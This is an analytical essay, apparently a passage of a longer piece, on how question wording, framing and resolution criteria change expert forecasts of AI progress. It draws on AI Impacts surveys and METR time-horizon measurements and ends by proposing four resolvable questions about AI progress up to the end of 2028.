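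Young's post also contains a chain of forecasts, though he never multiplied their probabilities. If his forecasts about one-to-ten-hour tasks (60%), the sense of speed (80%), OpenAI's progress (70%) and simple jobs (60%) were independent, the probability of all four coming true would be about 20%. The real figure should be higher, because progress at OpenAI would make the automation of simple jobs more likely. But a reader who finds his picture of 2029 plausible as a whole may be giving it a much higher probability than his forecasts imply.

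### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' surveys show the largest effect of wording on AI forecasts that still lacks a clear explanation. They ask about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

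In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly divided the researchers between the questions, and 1,714 answered the one about HLMI while 774 answered the one about FAOL. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The resulting dates are the years in which the average probability reaches 50%, though people often call them medians. The latest round ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The results cited here from that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

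| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, calls the questions "logically similar". If anything, FAOL should come first, because machines that can do every task can do every job, but machines could take over every job and still be bad at some task that nobody is paid to do. Yet the researchers' answers put FAOL more than half a century later in each survey.

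Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in the raw answers from 2023, so it doesn't come from the averaging. Among people who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, the median was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. People were also assigned to the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that the FAOL group contained more sceptics by chance, especially four times in a row.

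Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents to the FAOL question might have allowed for wars and other disasters. This can explain at most a small part of the difference between 30% and 2%, because to explain all of it, the typical respondent would have to think such a disruption was about 93% likely within 20 years.

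The survey's answers count against another suggestion, that people put FAOL late because "occupation" makes them think of physical work and "task" doesn't. The survey asked the FAOL group to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91) and science (77), where robotics wouldn't be the main obstacle to automation, followed by healthcare (56).

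Respondents may also have considered adoption, despite being told not to, because replacing a whole occupation sounds more like mass unemployment than doing a task does. The survey provides no way to check this.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before they gave a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an especially difficult job. The HLMI group did not get these questions first. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions.

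Respondents might also think of a "task" as something short. They could then expect machines to do every task before every job without contradicting themselves, for the same reason that Young's commenters distinguished a ten-hour task from an engineer's whole role. That might explain a gap of several years, but 69 years is a long gap to explain this way.

Part of the gap probably exists because many respondents had never thought about the question. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the effect to a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". A single word can sway people who make up an opinion on the spot, while those with firm views answer both versions the same way. He also points out that the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had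 already beaten top players in 2019. Specialists in computer vision or robot arms have no special reason to follow poker, or to have thought in detail about when all work will end.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance of it happening within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so the results should match.

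Researchers predict later dates when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. In 2023, those who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Earlier surveys found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. In an example that Alexander takes from the 2016 survey, experts who gave a year expected a 50% chance that AI could do a certain kind of image classification by 2020, while those who gave a probability didn't expect a 50% chance until 2026.

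The difference can be even larger for less familiar jobs. In 2023, researchers who gave the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 had a median answer of 50%. Among those who instead gave the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

The form of the question and the choice between tasks and occupations can also combine to produce very different forecasts from the same survey. The median response gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years among people who answered in years, but a 2% chance of FAOL within 20 years among people who answered in probabilities. Someone can report either figure as researchers' forecast for human-level AI, depending on whether they want an early or a late date.

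Alexander suspects that people who have to name a date often choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast for a milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had kept naming the same number of years away. That habit would affect Young's forecasts less directly, since he gave probabilities for a fixed year. AI Impacts' results suggest that if he had instead named the year by which a singularity had a 10% chance, he might have chosen one before 2029.

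### Describing an event in more detail

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes a related effect. They argued that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, so an event can seem more likely when it is described in more detail. In one experiment, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths have natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

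In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strongly the evidence that comes to mind favours it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a forecaster gives "a singularity by 2029" a support of 1 and "no singularity by 2029" a support of 9. The forecaster's probability of a singularity is then 1/10, or 10%. Now suppose someone replaces "a singularity" with a list: a software explosion at an American company, one at a Chinese company, or a sudden surge in economic growth. If the list doubles the support, the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If someone instead lists things that could prevent a singularity, such as chip shortages, regulation and war, and this doubles the support for "no singularity", the probability falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

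Wording seems to have changed the answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. It asked another 661 for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event can't be more likely, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause that outcome. The mean was also higher for the second question, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%, and the 2022 survey had the same result. Naming a specific way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine.

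The same effect may help explain the late dates for FAOL. Each difficult occupation that respondents consider is another way for full automation to fail, so listing them makes "not yet" seem more likely. The effect may also have lowered the estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who wrote that their answer was much lower than they would otherwise have guessed. Five of their ten steps concern events that could derail progress. A list of ten ways to build AGI might have raised their estimate, though neither list would necessarily produce a more accurate one.

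Examples can influence estimates even more than detail does. Grace and colleagues cite research in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think expertise might protect AI researchers from some of this effect.

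### How people report the answers

The wording can change again when someone summarises the forecasts, most obviously in the choice between the mean and the median. In the 2023 survey, the mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Some respondents had answered "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. About three such answers among 390 people would be enough to produce that mean.

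Averaging probabilities can also mislead. The mean chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12%, but the median was 2%, because a few people gave very high probabilities. It is therefore correct to say either that researchers give a 12% chance on average or that the typical researcher gives a 2% chance. For distant dates, the minority who think FAOL may never come lower the average, which doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

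A single date also hides disagreement. Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, so a median of around 50% would describe few of them.

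He combined the questions because readers rarely hear about both. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Combining the questions is debatable, because it treats them as one when nobody knows why their answers differ. But leaving out FAOL makes researchers sound far more confident of early AGI than they are.

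Readers can also mistake a mode for a firm prediction, as they did with the title of *AI 2027*, or miss a condition such as "if it happens before 2100". The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, so its unconditional median is the year by which its conditional forecast gives AGI a 62.5% chance of having arrived (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If the panel had given AGI only a 40% chance of arriving this century, the conditional median could still be 2050, but there would be no unconditional median before 2100.

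The institute also corrected a report that had stated that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the corrected report states that the average expert expected 23% of the *panel* to choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. These claims are very different, because an expert could be certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it.

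### Separating definitions from beliefs

When two people give different probabilities for the same phrase, they can find out why by listing several things the phrase could mean and each giving a probability for every meaning on the list.

Ana expects faster AI progress than Ben does, and her probability is higher than his in all three rows of the earlier table. But suppose they had only discussed whether AI would be able to "do month-long tasks" by the end of 2028. Ana, thinking of the harder field, would say 9%, while Ben, thinking of software at 50% success, would say 76%. Anyone listening would wrongly conclude that Ben expects much faster progress.

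Ana and Ben can then see how much of the gap comes from their definitions and how much from their beliefs about how fast AI is improving. If Ana switches to Ben's definition, her probability rises by 86 points, from 9% to 95%. That is 19 points above Ben's 76%, and this difference comes entirely from their beliefs. Its size depends on which definition they share, and it grows to 60 points if they both use 80% success on software.

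If Ana and Ben had agreed on every row, they could only have disagreed about which row the term should refer to. Young and his commenters came close to this method when they told each other what they had been imagining, but they never gave probabilities for one another's versions, so we can't tell from their exchange whether they disagreed about AI.

A shared list also exposes inconsistent answers, such as a higher probability for a stricter row than for a looser one. It works best if both people write down their answers before comparing them, and if both give probabilities or both give years. If one gives probabilities and the other gives years, they could have the same beliefs and still end up with dates 17 years apart.

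## Writing questions that can be resolved

Even if Ana and Ben agree on definitions, someone has to check what happened to find out which of them forecast better, and some questions are easier to check than others. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives a probability that AI will be able to do eight-hour software tasks, and anyone can check whether it can on METR's website. It also forecasts whether historians in 2060 will agree that humanity faced a greater than one-in-three chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2055. Far more people care about that question, but there is no settled way to count historians' opinions, and the answer is 34 years away.

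Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in choosing forecasting questions. They were planning forecasting tournaments about threats to human survival, where the most important questions may take decades to settle. They recommend mixing questions that are easy to settle but may not be relevant with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to settle.

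### Forecasts of task length and their outcomes

Most scoreable forecasts about task length use METR's time horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

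On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December would require horizons to double about every seven months, roughly the average pace since 2019. The experts seem to have expected that pace to continue, although recent estimates of the doubling time were closer to four months. The survey stayed open for three days after METR's announcement, so some of the panel could have seen the new figure before they answered.

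The institute also asked when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, so even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in early 2027.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative", because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

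In a forecast published on 30 December 2025, Ren and Khoja gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents would "be able to do software engineering tasks that would take humans 8+ hours", with "a 50% success rate or higher". Opus 4.6 met that condition within two months of publication, at least on METR's main estimate. A cautious judge might have waited, since its horizon was only 7.2 hours on METR's private tasks and 7.6 hours after the correction for noisy human times. The whole 95% interval for Mythos Preview is above eight hours, so by May it was much clearer that the condition had been met.

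Cotra gives another reason to be careful with the words "able to do". METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Other forecasters expected progress sooner than it came. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours at the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a reply noted that the faster curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best 80% horizon METR measured for a model released by then was 66 minutes. Forecasters who assumed a sharp acceleration in 2025 therefore expected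 progress too early, although those who expected the long-run trend to continue into 2026 expected it too late.

### How questions fail

Cotra's two forecasts are hard to compare with the outcome because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's best estimate for Mythos Preview, 17.4 hours, fits her January forecast, but the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which covers almost the whole range she considered likely at the time. She had warned that her colleagues might struggle to create tasks hard enough to last the year.

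The institute's eight-hour question has the same problem, even though eight hours is below the limit. Recent models' 50% horizons are about four to ten times as long as their 80% horizons. An AI with an 80% horizon of eight hours would therefore probably have a 50% horizon of at least 32 hours, twice what the old suite can measure reliably.

Redwood Research forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks at the end of 2026. This forecast is even harder to resolve because no public test suite contains enough projects of that length. Redwood also warns that horizons at higher reliability will be very sensitive to the choice of tasks.

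Cotra also questions whether hours remain a good unit for very long projects. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts and work on several at once. If AI agents can do the same, an AI that handles 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects without being much more capable. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. A question with a 100-hour threshold therefore has to specify whether the hours are one person's or a team's.

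METR's November update included longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe AI capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure". Adding tasks can also change the results for old models. METR (2026) reports that moving to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% but Opus 4.5's by only 11%. Someone who had bet that GPT-5's horizon was under three hours would have won on the old suite and lost on the new one. METR accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite, but that change can decide a bet near the threshold.

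A correction can also reverse the answer to a question within days. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. If a question had been whether any AI would exceed 14 hours by the end of February, the answer would have been yes on the closing date and no three days later. Sources can also disagree about a model long after its release. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, which is above all three of the institute's medians. Another estimate, 3 hours 6 minutes, is above only one of them.

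Publishers may also leave some models out of their results. METR has named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons, and it warns readers not to treat its published results as a complete record of the most capable models. If a question depends on what METR has published by a certain date, it could resolve "no" because AI isn't good enough or because METR hasn't tested the best model.

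A contest named in a question can end before the question resolves. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI uses the Loebner Silver Prize as the standard for its Turing test, but the contest last ran in 2019. If a chatbot seems to qualify now, someone will have to judge whether a different test was equally hard.

Some conditions are so loose that AI may have met them before anyone makes a forecast. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, includes a question about the year in which a model will first "propose an experiment designed to generate data for AI training". The writers presumably wanted an early sign of AI directing its own improvement. But a chatbot could already write such a proposal in 2023 if someone asked for one, and the experiment doesn't have to be original, useful or carried out.

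Questions about AI speeding up its own development are especially prone to this kind of dispute. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

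Suppose a question from early 2026 asked whether the pace of progress at a leading AI company would double by the end of the year. "About twice" suggests that it did, but 1.9 is just short of double. If the question requires AI to be the cause, "no" looks more likely, because METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and 80% of an increase from 1 to 2 would raise the pace only to 1.8. Anthropic had said in September that it had found no sustained doubling it could attribute to AI, so the two organisations could have resolved the same question differently within two months.

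Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold called "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who read METR's report and the policy, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. Outsiders can't check this properly because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

Even careful writers can define the same term in two ways. In the main text of its survey results, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AGI with a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote on the same page compares it with "top human performance". An AI could meet the first standard years before the second, for example by outperforming nine out of ten lawyers but not the best one.

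### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest protection is a fallback source. Ren and Khoja included one by allowing their eight-hour question to resolve "per METR's evaluation and/or other publicly available evaluations". If METR stopped publishing, another evaluator's results could resolve the question. But the wording doesn't say which source counts when two disagree, as they already do. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is below the required 50%, even though the tasks are shorter.

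Question writers can avoid this by ranking their sources and using the second only if the first disappears. Switching sources may still make the question easier or harder. At 80% success, Naam estimates a horizon of about nine minutes for research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's suite is more than ten times as long as either. A forecaster who expected a question to be resolved using METR's data could reasonably object if it were resolved using OpenAI's instead.

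Another option is a resolution council, a group that agrees in advance to settle questions by its best judgement. Open Philanthropy's list relies on one for figures that nobody publishes reliably, such as the amount of computation in the largest training run. A council can handle unexpected cases, but someone has to pay for its time, and forecasters may end up predicting its opinions. The list suggests that a council could settle a question about the risk from a much larger AI model, but acknowledges that the council's members might know no more about the risk than the forecasters do.

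Ren and Khoja have a single expert resolve some of their questions. For example, the mathematician Daniel Litt would decide whether, by the end of 2029, AI had written a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal. One expert is likely to be more consistent than a committee, but Litt could be unavailable by then or raise his standards as AI improves.

The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a much larger group. Its AGI question is whether more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists, so the same people forecast the answer and decide it. Readers also have to distinguish the chance of an event from the share of the panel who will say it happened. The institute has already had to correct a report that confused the two.

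Asking insiders isn't a reliable substitute. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Shared definitions can prevent some disputes. After METR's November report, many forecasters shortened their timelines, but *Quickly, There's No Time* points out that they were talking about different milestones. For instance, AI that automates AI research needn't be able to do every task on a computer. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was an early attempt to provide shared definitions. Question writers tag a question with the dictionary's version number, so later edits don't change what its terms mean.

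Open Philanthropy's list also defines terms that appear in several questions. A "leading lab" is one that, in the past two years, has trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest training run at the time. To measure how much labour AI has automated, judges estimate how many fewer hours people would need to work to produce the same results as in 2023. The list suggests that, by this method, technology has automated perhaps 95% of the secretarial work of 1960, mostly because people now type their own messages.

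The labour definition is much clearer than "AI takes most jobs", but its writers admit that applying it might need a small research project. Dictionaries also go out of date. Parallel's came out in 2019, six years before METR introduced the time horizon. If everyone uses the same definition, a flaw in it affects every question.

Even with definitions, a forecast can rely too heavily on one question, so Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of short-term questions. Each question should have a strong connection to the long-term outcome and as little connection as possible to the others. For a singularity, a cluster might include the pace of AI research, economic growth and the share of companies that AI runs without human managers. However, nobody can confirm the questions' connection to the outcome until it occurs.

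Conditional questions make explicit the assumed connection between a result and the outcome being forecast. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate if various hypothetical results occurred. Their answers show which results would change their minds, but nobody can score a forecast whose condition never comes true.

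Karger and colleagues propose "reciprocal scoring" for questions that events may never settle. Organisers put accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get a score within days, even for a forecast about 2050. The method rewards careful thought only if everyone expects the other team to think carefully too, and two teams that share a mistaken assumption will both score well.

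Question writers can also choose a quantity that is less likely to change when analysts revise their methods. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed much less than horizons did. Whether horizons double in under six months may therefore be a safer question than whether they exceed 20 hours. But doubling times can change too. METR's new task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

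### Young's two claims as four questions

Young's morning is in 2029, so each of these questions covers events up to 31 December 2028. The first two are about task length and the others about the singularity. "Leading lab" has the meaning given in Open Philanthropy's list.

| Question | Source and deadline | Fallback | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will an AI have a 50% time horizon of at least 10 hours on software tasks? | METR's best estimate on Time Horizon 1.1, as it stands 30 days after publication, for a model released by the end of 2028 | Another group's estimate from at least 100 software tasks on which it has timed people | Yes, in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours) |
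| 2. Will AI agents complete at least 50% of real research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, without help? | OpenAI's figures for any month up to December 2028, published by June 2029 | Google's figures for its own research tasks, then three outside engineers who grade a random sample from a leading lab | Not by October 2026 (35%) |
| 3. Will world output grow by at least 30% in a calendar year, after inflation? | The World Bank's figures for any year up to 2028, published by the end of 2029 | The International Monetary Fund's figures, then three economists named in advance | No (about 3% a year) |
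| 4. Will AI capabilities at a leading lab improve at least ten times as fast as Anthropic's did between March 2024 and October 2025? | METR's central estimate for any period of three months or more up to December 2028, published by June 2029 | A rise of at least 35 points in three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Not by October 2026 (about twice as fast at Anthropic) |

The first question tests the upper limit in Young's claim. AI has passed ten hours on this measure, so the claim that it is "only" capable of tasks of one to ten hours is false on this reading. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Young's 60% scores 0.36, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

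He could fairly object that he had Ngo's much broader standard in mind. The second question is closer to everyday work, and by that measure his claim is quite accurate for late 2026. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 13% in March. If the latter share kept rising by about three percentage points a month, it would pass 50% around March 2027, but OpenAI could change its methods or stop publishing before then.

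Neither question covers most of the work people do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. This test is closer to what many people want to know, but its result depends on what one employer expects of its staff.

The third question uses growth in a single year because a test over a longer period would detect a sudden acceleration too late. Ren and Khoja give a 75% chance that world output will double within some four-year period ending before the end of 2040. That test would be nearly useless for the four years to the end of 2028. If output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double. A sudden jump of 30% in 2028 would not be enough.

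The tenfold threshold in the fourth question comes from the argument about explosive progress in AI Impacts' survey. A threshold of two would be too close to METR's current estimate, and few people would call a doubling a singularity. METR cautions that its estimate of the acceleration may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

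The third and fourth questions could resolve differently. If AI research became ten times faster in 2028 but companies took years to use the results, the fourth would resolve "yes" and the third "no". Young's 90% can't be scored until he, or whoever uses his forecast, decides whether that would count as a singularity. If either event is enough, his 10% has to be the probability that at least one of them happens. If both have to happen, the probability can't be higher than that of the less likely one.
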